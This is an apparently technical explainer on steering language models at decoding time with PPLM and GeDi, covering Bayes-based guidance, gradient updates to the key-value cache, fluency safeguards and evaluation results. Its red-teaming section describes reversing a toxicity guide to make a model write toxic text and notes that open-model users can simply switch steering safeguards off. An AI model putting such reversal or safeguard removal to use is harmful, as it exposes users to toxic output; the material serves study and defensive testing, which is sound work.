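# GeDi and PPLM: steering language models away from harmful text, and using steering in red-teaming

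## Steering a language model while it writes

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, picking each piece according to probabilities learned from a large body of existing writing. Much of that writing comes from the internet, so the model can reproduce insults, slurs and people's private details. Decoding-time steering methods change what the model writes as it writes, without retraining it. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) presents one such method, PPLM, developed mostly at Uber AI. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) presents a faster one from Salesforce Research.

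GeDi and PPLM both use a guide to steer the base model, which is the model that writes the text. The guide signals whether the text has some attribute, such as a topic, a tone or toxicity, and it may be a small model or a list of words. Neither method changes the base model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. More recently, *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods that act on a model's internal representations, using 17 datasets that cover seven aspects of safety.

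### From probabilities to words

The pieces of text are tokens: whole words, parts of words, punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands of entries. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each one and dividing by the total. Three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0 would get 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of a whole text *x* is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it:

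p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less probable tokens. The program divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. In the example above, a temperature of 0.5 raises the leading token from 67% to 87%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 51%. Many systems also restrict the draw to the *k* most probable tokens.

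Random sampling and greedy decoding both have drawbacks. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts most of its probability on Canberra but leaves some on Sydney, Melbourne and other cities, so random sampling sometimes gives a wrong answer even though the model's first choice was right. Greedy decoding avoids this but tends to repeat the same phrases, so Keskar and colleagues combined it with a penalty on tokens that had already appeared. Krause and colleagues adopted this combination for GeDi, while Dathathri and colleagues sampled from the ten most probable tokens for PPLM. The results in the two original papers therefore reflect different decoding rules as well as different ways of steering.

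Researchers often judge the fluency of steered text by its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. To compute it, they average the negative logarithm of each token's probability and then undo the logarithm. A text of three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if four tokens had been equally likely at every step. Lower perplexity usually goes with more fluent text, but perplexity can stay nearly the same when human raters find the text less fluent. When Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, toward positive or negative sentiment, average perplexity hardly changed (42.1 without steering, 41.8 with it), while human raters' average fluency score fell from 3.54 to 2.79 out of 5.

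### Adding a classifier to a language model

An ordinary language model supplies p(x), the probability of a text. A classifier supplies something else, p(a|x), the probability that a given text has attribute *a*. Bayes' rule joins the two:

p(x|a) ∝ p(x) · p(a|x)

The left side is the probability of a text given that it has the attribute. Someone who wants only civil text would like to sample from this distribution. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The full rule also divides by p(a), the overall share of texts with the attribute, but p(a) is the same for every text, so it only rescales the result. A model of text and a classifier therefore make a conditional generator together, though neither was trained to be one. Dathathri and colleagues took the idea from image generation, where earlier researchers had attached classifiers to a general image model in the same way.

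To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose a base model is continuing "My neighbour is" and has three candidates for the next word.

| Next word | Base model | Guide: chance the text is non-toxic | After steering away from toxicity | After steering toward toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kind | 50% | 0.98 | 62% | 5% |
| away | 30% | 0.98 | 37% | 3% |
| an insult | 20% | 0.05 | 1% | 92% |

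The fourth column is the second multiplied by the third, rescaled so that the results add up to 100%. The insult's probability drops from one in five to about one in eighty. The last column is calculated the same way, but with the chance that the text *is* toxic (0.02, 0.02 and 0.95) in place of the third column.

The guide changes the base model's probabilities only when its scores differ between continuations. If it also gave the insult 0.98, because the insult was a slur missing from the training data, rescaling would return the base model's 50, 30 and 20. The same would happen if the guide scored all three continuations as equally toxic.

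The formula applies to whole texts, and no computer can score every possible text. One option is to generate several complete texts and keep the one that the classifier rates best. The other is to apply the rule at every token, as the table does, multiplying each candidate's probability by the guide's estimate for the text so far plus that candidate. This is still exact Bayes if the guide can predict from an unfinished sentence what the finished text will be like, which is harder than classifying a complete comment. The token-by-token method is also slow with an ordinary classifier, which must process each candidate separately. PPLM avoids this by using the classifier's gradients to shift the base model's internal state, and GeDi by comparing a small model's predictions under two opposite labels. Both approximate the formula, and Krause and colleagues call their own weighting rules heuristics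 that may not be the best available.

### Building the control in by training

The more familiar way to change a model's behaviour is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In the version called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will rank highly. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so a developer who wants the output to have a new attribute has to train the model again.

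For CTRL, Keskar and colleagues instead trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on 140 gigabytes of text. They put a control code, a label for the source or kind of text, in front of each training passage, so the model directly learned p(x|c), the probability of a text given its code. Training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores of Google's specialised hardware. Given the opening words in the table above, the model produced a complaint about the neighbours with the code for a relationship forum, and a quarrel over a swimming pool with the code for a legal forum.

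In a comparison by Dathathri and colleagues, human raters found the intended sentiment in 76.7% of CTRL's samples and 70.0% of PPLM's. But CTRL's developers must choose its control codes before training starts, and CTRL had no matching code for two of the seven topics in the PPLM experiments (military and space). A PPLM guide, by contrast, needs about a thousand trained parameters for each attribute, or none if it is a word list.

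Krause and colleagues pointed out a more serious problem for safety, which is that a control code specifies what kind of text to imitate, so it is less useful for keeping something out. The model also picks up other features of the text it imitates. CTRL's sentiment codes came from Amazon reviews, and when Krause and colleagues asked it to continue the openings of book chapters in a positive or negative tone, raters thought that about 30% of the results resembled Amazon reviews, compared with 8% for unsteered GPT-2. GeDi also uses a model trained on labels, but only to guide the base model, which still writes the text.

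Training has nonetheless remained the usual approach in commercial systems. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023) described four techniques popular among developers: editing the training data, fine-tuning on examples, reinforcement learning with human or AI feedback, and filtering prompts and finished outputs. It did not list decoding-time steering. Filters are the most similar, since they also leave the model's weights unchanged, but they act before the model starts writing or after it finishes.

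### Red-teaming and the two roles of steering

Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make a model behave harmfully, so that its developers can fix the failures. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) write that the term came from the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" played the Soviet Union, and later spread to computer security. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Feffer and colleagues found this definition too vague to base regulation on. The six industry exercises they examined differed in who did the testing, what the testers looked for and how much the companies published.

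*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gave a narrower definition of red-teaming for language models, which fits the research on steering better. The tester looks for test cases in ordinary language that cause a target model to produce harmful text. The test cases have to be in ordinary language because the tester wants to find failures that real users might run into, and a string of nonsense characters that breaks the model is poor evidence of such failures.

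On 24 February 2023, Nazneen Rajani, Nathan Lambert and Lewis Tunstall published *Red-Teaming Large Language Models* on the blog of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models and datasets. Rajani was also a co-author of the GeDi paper. The post describes failures of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and names GeDi and PPLM as ways to steer a model away from such failures once someone has found them. Its evidence is a single prompt with GPT-3's output before and after GeDi, which illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it. The post also overstates PPLM's usefulness, because PPLM has to alter the model's internal state, which outside users of GPT-3 could not reach. GeDi needs only the base model's next-token probabilities, and its released code worked through OpenAI's public interface to GPT-3.

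In the post, red-teaming finds the problem and steering is a possible remedy, but steering can also find problems. The last column of the table uses the same base model and guide as the column before it but reverses the preference, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged that "nearly the same mechanism" could make a model's language more toxic. A tester can use reversed steering before release, where, unlike a remedy, it is more successful the more real failures it brings out.

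Such a tester can steer either the target model or the questions it is asked. Steering the target toward toxicity shows what it can be made to write, but exaggerates how often users would see it. In the example, the insult's probability is 92% with the guide but 20% with the base model alone. Perez and colleagues instead steered the questions. They had one language model write questions for another, directed the first with short prompts and further training, and used a classifier to pick out the offensive replies. The target wrote those replies without being steered. The failures still need to be fixed, and in DeepMind's announcement of the work, Perez and colleagues presented their method as one of many components needed to find harms and then mitigate them.

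### Four premises behind the remedy

Steering works as a remedy for harmful text only if the guide detects harm, its signal changes the output, the text stays useful, and whoever runs the model keeps the guide switched on. Each of these conditions can fail independently.

The guides in the PPLM and GeDi toxicity experiments were trained on the same public collection of online comments, which people had labelled as toxic or not. Such a guide can at best reproduce the labellers' judgement, and often does worse. Perez and colleagues, who relied on such a classifier for their own tests, warned that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased, so they miss some harms and flag innocent text. Krause and colleagues suggested that GeDi might also filter out bias and misinformation with the right training data, but they did not test this.

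Even a guide that scores every candidate correctly may not change the outcome. Suppose a hostile prompt leads the base model to give the insult a 99.9% probability and "kind" 0.1%. Applying the guide's scores from the table lowers the insult's probability only to 98%. The obvious fix is to strengthen the guide, and both methods have a setting for this.

Steering too strongly can make the text worse. Dathathri and colleagues found that the text soon became unrealistic if they followed the classifier's signal unchecked, so they had to add terms that keep it close to the base model. Safeguards can also make a model less useful, even when its text is fluent. Rajani, Lambert and Tunstall considered a cruder method, in which a classifier answers any risky prompt with a canned response, and objected that it would make the model evasive much of the time. Ji and colleagues similarly described the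 control techniques of 2023 as "more like sledgehammers than scalpels", since a model that is not allowed to write about violence may also be unable to summarise the plot of a violent film.

The fourth premise is that the people running the model will keep the guide in place. Setting PPLM's strength to zero restores the original model exactly, which helps researchers but also helps anyone who wants the toxic output. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep the guide on for all its users. But Ji and colleagues noted that most safeguards are voluntary, and that people who download an open model can adapt it as they like. Further training can weaken fine-tuned safeguards, even when nobody intends it. A guide is even easier to remove, because the base model's weights never changed and anyone who has them can run the model without it.

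## PPLM: gradients that shift the model's internal state

PPLM adjusts temporary numbers that the base model computes from the text so far and reuses for each new token. Dathathri and colleagues tested the method on a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, adjusting these numbers before each token to make that token more likely to fit the chosen attribute.

Madotto, Molino and Liu (2019), in *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models*, objected that generating whole texts until a classifier accepts one could take extremely long, because a text could be about so many other things. PPLM instead adapts Langevin sampling, which draws from a distribution by repeatedly moving in the direction that raises the log probability and adding random noise. PPLM leaves out the noise, so the only randomness comes from drawing the token at the end, and its output may not match the distribution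 p(x|a) exactly.

### One generation step

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network built from a stack of layers. In each layer, every token has two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, it compares that token with the keys of the earlier tokens to calculate a weight for each one, then uses those weights to average their values. Programs usually store the keys and values to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

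Dathathri and colleagues call this store H. The earlier text affects later tokens only through H, so PPLM only has to change H. They describe these changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past". The words already written stay the same, but the model draws different information from them.

PPLM chooses each token as follows:

1. The base model runs forward over the text so far and produces its ordinary probabilities for the next token. PPLM keeps a copy of them.
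2. The attribute model scores how well the text and its likely next token fit the attribute.
3. A backward pass, the calculation normally used to train a network, works out the gradient of that score. The gradient gives the direction in which to move each number in H to raise the score, and how strongly the score would respond.
4. PPLM moves H a small distance in that direction. It then returns to step 2 with the changed H, making 3 to 10 such updates in all.
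5. The base model runs forward again with the changed H and produces new probabilities.
6. PPLM combines these with the copy from step 1, keeps the ten most probable tokens, and draws one of them at random.

The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

ΔH is the total change to H and starts at zero for each new token. p(a | H + ΔH) is the attribute model's estimate that the text has attribute *a*, given the changed store, and g is the gradient of its logarithm. The step size α is the main control of steering strength. ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, which PPLM calculates separately for each layer, and the exponent γ sets how much the formula evens out differences in gradient length. If γ is 0, a gradient twice as long gives a step twice as long, while if γ is 1, every step has length α.

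For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues used ten updates with α = 0.03 and γ = 1. For topics, they used three updates with α = 0.01 and γ = 1.5, and divided by the largest gradient seen so far in the passage instead of the current one. This makes the steps smaller where a topic word is unlikely, since such a word should appear somewhere in the passage but not at every position. For topics, they also changed the keys and values of only the five most recent tokens, which they found made the text more fluent.

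The changes carry over from one token to the next because Uber AI's code passes the changed keys and values to the next step and adds a new ΔH to them. The ordinary probabilities in step 1, however, come from running the unmodified model on the text so far, without the changed keys and values. That text still includes the words already generated under steering.

PPLM takes much more computation than ordinary generation, which needs one forward pass per token. With the sentiment settings, the code makes 22 forward passes and 10 backward passes per token, and with the topic settings it makes 5 and 3. GeDi is faster largely because it uses no gradients. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, by Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), describes another way to avoid this computation. They computed a fixed change to the keys and values in advance, from pairs of contrasting example prompts,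 and added it once, after the model had read the user's prompt. They used it to make small models reason step by step, not to reduce toxicity.

### Word lists and one-layer classifiers

The simpler of PPLM's two attribute models is a "bag of words", a list of words typical of a topic. Its score is the logarithm of the total probability that the base model gives to the listed words:

log p(a|x) = log( p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ) )

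Here p(w₁) is the probability that the next token is the first word on the list, and so on. The list for space has 18 words, among them "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". If the model gives them a combined probability of 2%, the score is −3.9. Increasing the total to 10% raises the score to −2.3, regardless of which words gain. The code ignores any listed word that is more than one token long.

A word list scores only the next token and doesn't directly account for the preceding text, but its effect extends beyond the listed words. When steered toward science, GPT-2 continued "The issue focused on" with a passage that mentioned a question and philosophers before "laws", the first word from the list. Dathathri and colleagues compared this with weighted decoding, a cruder method that in their version multiplied the probability of each listed word by 11 and left the model's internal state unchanged.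 In that comparison, human raters judged 35.7% of the weighted-decoding texts to be on topic, against 47.8% of the PPLM texts. But PPLM drew from ten candidates and weighted decoding from five, so the internal changes may not explain the whole gap.

Tone is harder to capture in a list, so PPLM uses a trained classifier for sentiment. In its last layer, GPT-2 represents each token as a hidden state of 1,024 numbers. The classifier averages these hidden states over the whole text and applies a single layer of weights, with 1,025 parameters for each label. It can be this small because it uses the representation of the text that GPT-2 has already computed. Its training data were sentences from film reviews, but it could also steer texts that began with "The potato" or "The lake".

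At step 2, the next token hasn't been chosen yet, so PPLM gives the classifier a blend of all possible next tokens in its place. The model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and PPLM averages these embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. If the candidates were "good" at 70% and "bad" at 30%, the blend would be 0.7 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.3 times that of "bad". PPLM feeds the blend through the model as if it were an ordinary token and includes the resulting hidden state in the average that the classifier scores. A gradient can't pass through a random choice of one token, but it can pass through the blend back to H because the blend changes smoothly with the probabilities.

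Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. The blend is not a real word, and its score may differ from the average score of the words in it. The method also looks only one token ahead, so an update doesn't account for how the sentence might end.

PPLM steers away from an attribute by following the gradient in the opposite direction. Dathathri and colleagues did this with a toxicity classifier to reduce toxic output.

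### Keeping the text readable

Following the attribute model alone soon produces nonsense. A classifier is trained on text that people wrote, so its scores mean little for strings that nobody would write, and repeated updates tend to find such strings that score highly. Madotto and colleagues give "great great great great great" as an example of what steering toward positive sentiment can produce without a check on fluency. Image classifiers can similarly assign high confidence to the label of a familiar object when given a meaningless pattern.

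PPLM has two safeguards, both of which use the unmodified model as the standard of normal text. The first is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL = Σ p̃(w) · log( p̃(w) / p(w) )

The sum is over every word *w* in the vocabulary, where p(w) is the word's probability under the unmodified model and p̃(w) is its probability after the changes to H. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and becomes large if steering gives high probability to words that were very unlikely under the unmodified model. PPLM multiplies the divergence by 0.01 and subtracts it from the attribute score before calculating the gradient, so each update accounts for both the attribute and closeness to the original model.

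The second safeguard comes after the updates, when PPLM draws the token from a weighted geometric mean of the two distributions:

p̃(w)^γgm · p(w)^(1−γgm) / β

The weight γgm lies between 0 and 1, and β rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Dathathri and colleagues found that weights from 0.8 to 0.95 worked well. They adapted the idea from *Simple Fusion* (Stahlberg, Cross and Stoyanov, 2018), which multiplied the next-word probabilities of a translation model by those of a language model. In PPLM the two exponents add up to 1, so if steering changes nothing, the formula returns the original probabilities.

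Suppose the text so far is "The potato is", the topic is science, and the vocabulary has three words, of which only "experiment" is on the science list.

| Next word | Unmodified model | After the updates | Geometric mean, weight 0.9 | Geometric mean, weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | 60% | 20% | 26% | 46% |
| grown | 39% | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| experiment | 1% | 50% | 39% | 9% |

With a weight of 0.9, the figure for "experiment" is 0.5^0.9 × 0.01^0.1, or about 0.338. The same calculation gives 0.223 for "tasty" and 0.308 for "grown". The three add up to 0.869, which is β, and dividing 0.338 by 0.869 gives 39%.

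At these settings neither safeguard is very strict. In the example, the KL divergence is 1.66, so the penalty is 0.017, while the updates have raised the attribute score by 3.9. After the geometric mean is applied, the ungrammatical "experiment" is still the most likely word. Even a word that the unmodified model gave a one-in-a-million chance would keep about a quarter of its steered probability before rescaling. Dathathri and colleagues did not remove the safeguards one at a time in their main experiments, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

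The step size matters at least as much. Dathathri and colleagues had GPT-2 continue "The potato" with the science list at nine different strengths. At 0.001 the result was an ordinary description of the plant and its uses. At 0.01 GPT-2 produced a claim that researchers at Johns Hopkins University had found potatoes to be more toxic when grown on genetically engineered wheat. At 0.05 the second sentence broke down into repetitions of the word "experiment", and at 0.1 the first sentence did. One remedy for this repetition was to stop the updates after the first 20 tokens and let the model continue from there. The Johns Hopkins passage is fluent and on topic, but the finding is nonsense, and neither the word list nor the safeguards check whether a statement is true.

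### Steering or picking the best of several

An attribute model can also rank finished texts, which requires no gradients. To separate the effects of steering and reranking, Dathathri and colleagues compared four versions: GPT-2 alone, GPT-2 with reranking, PPLM alone, and PPLM with reranking. To rerank, they generated ten texts, discarded the most repetitive, and kept those the attribute model scored highest.

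The PPLM evaluation covered seven topics with 20 openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on", which gave 420 texts for each version. For sentiment, it used 15 openings and 90 texts per version. Nine outside annotators rated the texts, with three judging each pair for topic or sentiment. They also rated each text's fluency from 1 to 5.

| Version | On topic | Fluency (topics) | Intended sentiment | Fluency (sentiment) |
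|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranked only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Steered only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Steered and reranked | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

These figures come from the paper's tables. The body text swaps the first two topic results, but the results for individual topics support the order given here.

For topics, nearly all of the improvement came from steering. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting the model's internal state is more effective than reweighting its output. But the comparison put reranking at a disadvantage. Without steering, only about one text in ten was on topic, and the researchers kept the best three of every ten. Even with perfect ranking, at most about 37% of the kept texts would have been on topic. The actual figure was 15.8%, which suggests that the word list was also bad at recognising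 on-topic texts.

For sentiment, reranking alone did slightly better than steering alone, and without the loss of fluency. It also had an easier task, since here the researchers kept only the best text of each ten. The two directions differed a great deal:

| Version | Positive when asked for positive | Negative when asked for negative |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.7% | 34.8% |
| Reranked only | 28.1% | 54.8% |
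| Steered only | 41.5% | 37.8% |
| Steered and reranked | 74.8% | 72.6% |

GPT-2 already wrote negative texts about a third of the time, and steering alone barely raised that share. It rarely wrote positive texts, and for those, steering alone beat reranking, which means generating several texts and choosing among them. A smaller test with clickbait headlines fits this pattern. Raters judged 36.3% of the unsteered texts to be clickbait, 33.3% of the steered ones, 48.9% of the reranked ones and 60.7% of those that were both steered and reranked. Steering seems to add most when the base model seldom writes the wanted kind of text, while reranking can work better when the model often does, and it doesn't disturb the writing.

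Combining steering with reranking worked best in both sentiment directions. Reranking added 34 percentage points for steered texts and 22 for unsteered ones, probably because steering produced more suitable texts to choose from. Reranking also recovered about two thirds of the fluency lost to steering, partly by discarding repetitive texts. A separate classifier, trained on different film reviews, also rated the combination best, but with smaller gaps: 52.2% for unsteered texts, 62.2% for reranked, 64.4% for steered and 78.8% for both.

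The loss of fluency matters for safety because Dathathri and colleagues did not use reranking in their toxicity experiments. They generated one text at a time, with ten updates per token and a step size of 0.02, a little below the 0.03 they used for sentiment. Of the four versions, "steered only" matches this setup most closely, and its fluency fell to 2.79.

### Uneven results across topics

Results varied widely around the 51.7% average for topics. With steering and reranking together, PPLM was on topic in 69.4% of texts for politics, 64.4% for computers, 61.7% for science, 54.2% for religion, 45.0% for space, 40.6% for law and 27.2% for the military. The figures for steering alone on computers and space, 5.8% and 4.7%, look like misprints, because they would make the average across the seven topics 33.8%, not the 46.9% in the main table. They do, however, fit Dathathri and colleagues'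 description of these two topics as harder.

Weighted decoding was on topic more often than PPLM for law (63.3%) and the military (33.3%), although raters judged it in separate comparisons. Over the five topics that CTRL, the model trained with control codes, could cover, it was on topic in 50.0% of its texts, against 56.0% for PPLM. CTRL's results ranged from 100% for religion to 25% for law, with only 20 texts per topic. PPLM most clearly beat a version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on human ratings to write positively. PPLM produced positive text 84.4% of the time, and the fine-tuned model no more than 26.7%.

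Some openings are hard to steer toward a given topic. Dathathri and colleagues had to double or triple the step size to turn "The chicken" or "The pizza" toward subjects such as politics or religion. Most of the results were odd but readable, but the one about pizza and space ended in a sentence that used the word "space" ten times.

Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, attributed this kind of failure to applying the signal at every position, including those where no word on the topic would make sense. They used PPLM to steer the same size of GPT-2 toward military topics, again starting from "The potato". At the highest strength, after the words "one of the world's first", PPLM's top candidate was "war", while the unsteered model's leading candidates included vegetables, crops and fruits. The sentence went on to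 call the potato one of the world's first war weapons. Dathathri and colleagues had tried to prevent this for topics by dividing by the largest gradient so far, but that was not enough in the potato example.

Gu and colleagues then measured how much steering reduced fluency. They steered toward positive continuations of "My dog died" and "The food is awful" at a range of strengths. On average, PPLM raised the probability of positive sentiment, as judged by a classifier, from 27.0% to 47.6%, while perplexity rose from 21.8 to 40.7. They then weakened the signal wherever the base model gave little probability to positive words, and strengthened it elsewhere. Perplexity fell to 28.3, with almost no loss of positive sentiment (47.2%).

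Comparisons with PPLM also depend on the settings. In the notes to their released code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn that the default models differ from those in the paper, and that the best settings for them differ from the published ones by a factor of about five. A researcher who used the published settings with the default models could make PPLM look worse than it is.

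## GeDi: two small models that score every next word

Steering GPT-2 exactly with an ordinary classifier would take about 50,000 classifier passes for each output token, one for every candidate in the vocabulary. Checking only the most likely candidates takes fewer passes, but each candidate still needs its own.

GeDi (short for "generative discriminator" and pronounced "Jedi") gets its scores from a language model instead, because each run produces a number for every token in the model's vocabulary. Krause and colleagues ran one small class-conditional language model twice on the same text, once with the control code for the wanted attribute and once with an "anti-control code" for its opposite. These two runs replace the 50,000 that a classifier of the same size would need.

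### From two predictions to a classification

A class-conditional model can classify a text because it predicts the text better when it has the right label. In their announcement of GeDi in September 2020, Krause and colleagues used the sentence "It was amazing, I loved it!" as an example. With the positive code, the model's average loss (the negative logarithm of each token's probability) is 2.4 per token, and with the negative code it is 2.9. A lower loss means a higher probability, so the sentence is more likely to be positive. If the training data contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts, Bayes' rule gives

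p(c | x) = p(x | c) / [ p(x | c) + p(x | c̄) ]

where *c* is the wanted code and *c̄* the anti-control code.

During generation, *x* is the text so far plus one candidate for the next token. Its probability under either code is a product of two factors:

p(x₁…xₜ | c) = p(x₁…xₜ₋₁ | c) · p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, c)

The first factor is the same for every candidate, and the program already has it from earlier steps. The second is the model's ordinary next-token prediction, which a single run provides for the whole vocabulary. After the two runs, the program can classify all 50,000 candidates with simple arithmetic.

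However, this formula stops being useful on long texts. The example sentence has eight tokens, so a difference of 0.5 per token makes it about 55 times as probable under the positive code, and the formula rates it 98% positive. A passage of 100 tokens with the same difference would be e⁵⁰ times as probable. It would score almost exactly 100% even if the next word were "awful". Every candidate for the next word would get practically the same score, so the guide would have no effect.

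Krause and colleagues therefore raised each probability to the power 1/t, where *t* is the number of tokens in the text:

p(c | x₁…xₜ) = p(x₁…xₜ | c)^(1/t) / [ p(x₁…xₜ | c)^(1/t) + p(x₁…xₜ | c̄)^(1/t) ]

The score now depends on the average difference per token instead of the total. The eight-token sentence and the 100-token passage both score 62%, so the next word can still move the score up or down.

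### Weighting and filtering the candidates

GeDi combines the scores with the base model's predictions by weighted decoding:

p_w(xₜ) ∝ p_LM(xₜ) · p(c | x₁…xₜ)^ω

Here p_LM is the base model's probability for the token, and the exponent ω sets the strength of the guide. At ω = 0 the guide has no effect, at ω = 1 the rule is the same as the multiplication in the table about the neighbour, and larger values favour the wanted attribute more strongly.

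Krause and colleagues illustrated the scoring with the opening "The party was" and a guide trained on film reviews. The guide's probabilities in the table below are theirs, but the base model's probabilities and the exponent of 2 are invented. For simplicity, the calculation leaves out the three opening words and the division by length.

| Next word | Guide, positive code | Guide, negative code | Score | Base model | After steering |
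|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| amazing | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 10% | 60% |
| awful | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |
| cinematic | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 1% | 2% |
| okay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 20% | 37% |

The score for "amazing" is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.9. Squaring it and multiplying by the base model's 0.10 gives 0.081. The same calculation gives 0.001 for "awful", 0.0025 for "cinematic" and 0.05 for "okay". The four results add up to 0.1345, and dividing 0.081 by this total gives 60%. The last column covers only these four words, so it adds up to 100%.

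The word "cinematic" shows why GeDi contrasts two codes. A model trained on film reviews gives film vocabulary a high probability everywhere, even after "The party was". If it generated the text itself with the positive code, it would produce "cinematic" more than twice as often as "amazing". But "cinematic" is equally likely under both codes, so its score is a neutral 0.5 and the bias cancels out. The word stays rare because the base model gives it a low probability here. However, the contrast removes only what the two sets of training texts have in common. If they also differ in a way unrelated to the attribute, the guide will steer by that difference too.

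After weighting, GeDi removes some candidates. It ranks them by score, keeps the highest-ranked ones until their steered probabilities add up to at least 1 − ρ, and discards the rest. For sentiment, Krause and colleagues set ρ to 0.7, which makes the threshold 30%. In the example, "amazing" reaches the threshold by itself, so it would be the only word left. This method adapts top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches *p*. GeDi instead ranks tokens by how well they fit the attribute, so it can discard a very probable word that fits badly.

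Dividing by length makes each new word matter less to the average as the text grows, and filtering also makes up for this. If the earlier text fits both codes equally well, "amazing" scores 9 times as high as "awful" at the first token, 1.25 times as high at the tenth and only 1.02 times as high at the hundredth. With an exponent of 30, which Krause and colleagues used for sentiment, the ratio becomes 729 at the tenth token but only 1.9 at the hundredth. Weighting therefore acts very strongly at the start of a passage and weakly later on. Filtering weakens less because dividing by length doesn't change how the candidates rank.

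Krause and colleagues tested the two steps separately, with settings that gave similar perplexity. Filtering alone produced the intended sentiment in 95% of texts, according to a separate classifier. Weighting alone did so in 86%, even with ω raised to 600, and the two together did so in 96%. For detoxification, weighting alone worked better than filtering alone, and the combination again worked best.

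### Training the guide

Krause and colleagues made the sentiment guide by fine-tuning a 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on IMDb film reviews, each paired with a positive or negative code. Training a guide took less than a day on a single graphics processor.

The 2020 preprint and the version published in November 2021 describe different training. In the published version, the model simply learns to predict each token from the code and the tokens before it, as CTRL did. This is the generative loss. The preprint by Krause and colleagues added a discriminative loss, which penalises the model directly for putting a text in the wrong class:

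L = λ · L_generative + (1 − λ) · L_discriminative

Krause and colleagues compared a λ of 0.6 with a λ of 1, which leaves only the generative loss. They added the second term because a model can become very good at predicting reviews without learning much about what separates positive ones from negative ones, since most words in a review would be equally likely in either kind. In the announcement, they wrote that the combined training made the guides much stronger classifiers and better at steering.

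The published version dropped the discriminative loss and an extra threshold in the filtering step. Its guides still produced the intended sentiment in at least 96% of texts, so strong control over sentiment doesn't require the more complicated training. The results below come from the published version.

### Speed

Krause and colleagues measured generation speed on one graphics processor with GPT2-XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, as the base model. GPT2-XL alone took 0.060 seconds per token, GeDi took 0.095 and PPLM took 3.116. At these speeds, a passage of 256 tokens takes 15 seconds without steering, 24 seconds with GeDi and more than 13 minutes with PPLM.

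GeDi's extra computation depends on the size of the guide, not the base model. Two runs of a 345-million-parameter guide involve a little under half as many parameters as one run of GPT2-XL, which roughly matches the measured increase of 58%. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, the same runs would add about 0.4%. PPLM's extra computation grows with the size of the base model because every update runs through the whole model. It also grows with the length of the text when PPLM updates the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens.

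A very small classifier could also be fast enough to check every candidate. Krause and colleagues tried this with an LSTM (an older, simpler kind of network) with 600 hidden units. It was slightly slower than GeDi, used more memory and steered less well. It produced the intended sentiment in 73% of texts, and its perplexity was 16.6, compared with 13.5 for GeDi.

### Sentiment in the openings of books

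Krause and colleagues tested whether a guide trained on film reviews could steer other kinds of writing. They gave several models 50 passages from the beginnings of book chapters to continue in a positive or negative tone. Three annotators rated each continuation from 1 to 5 for positivity, fluency and resemblance to a book. A separate classifier judged whether the text had the intended sentiment.

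| Version | Positivity, steered positive | Intended sentiment | Positivity, steered negative | Intended sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi, greedy | 3.73 | 96% | 2.15 | 96% |
| GeDi, top-p | 3.82 | 100% | 2.04 | 98% |
| PPLM, greedy | 3.70 | 76% | 2.57 | 78% |
| PPLM, top-p | 3.47 | 66% | 2.56 | 62% |
| Guide writing the text itself, greedy | 3.13 | 62% | 2.30 | 76% |

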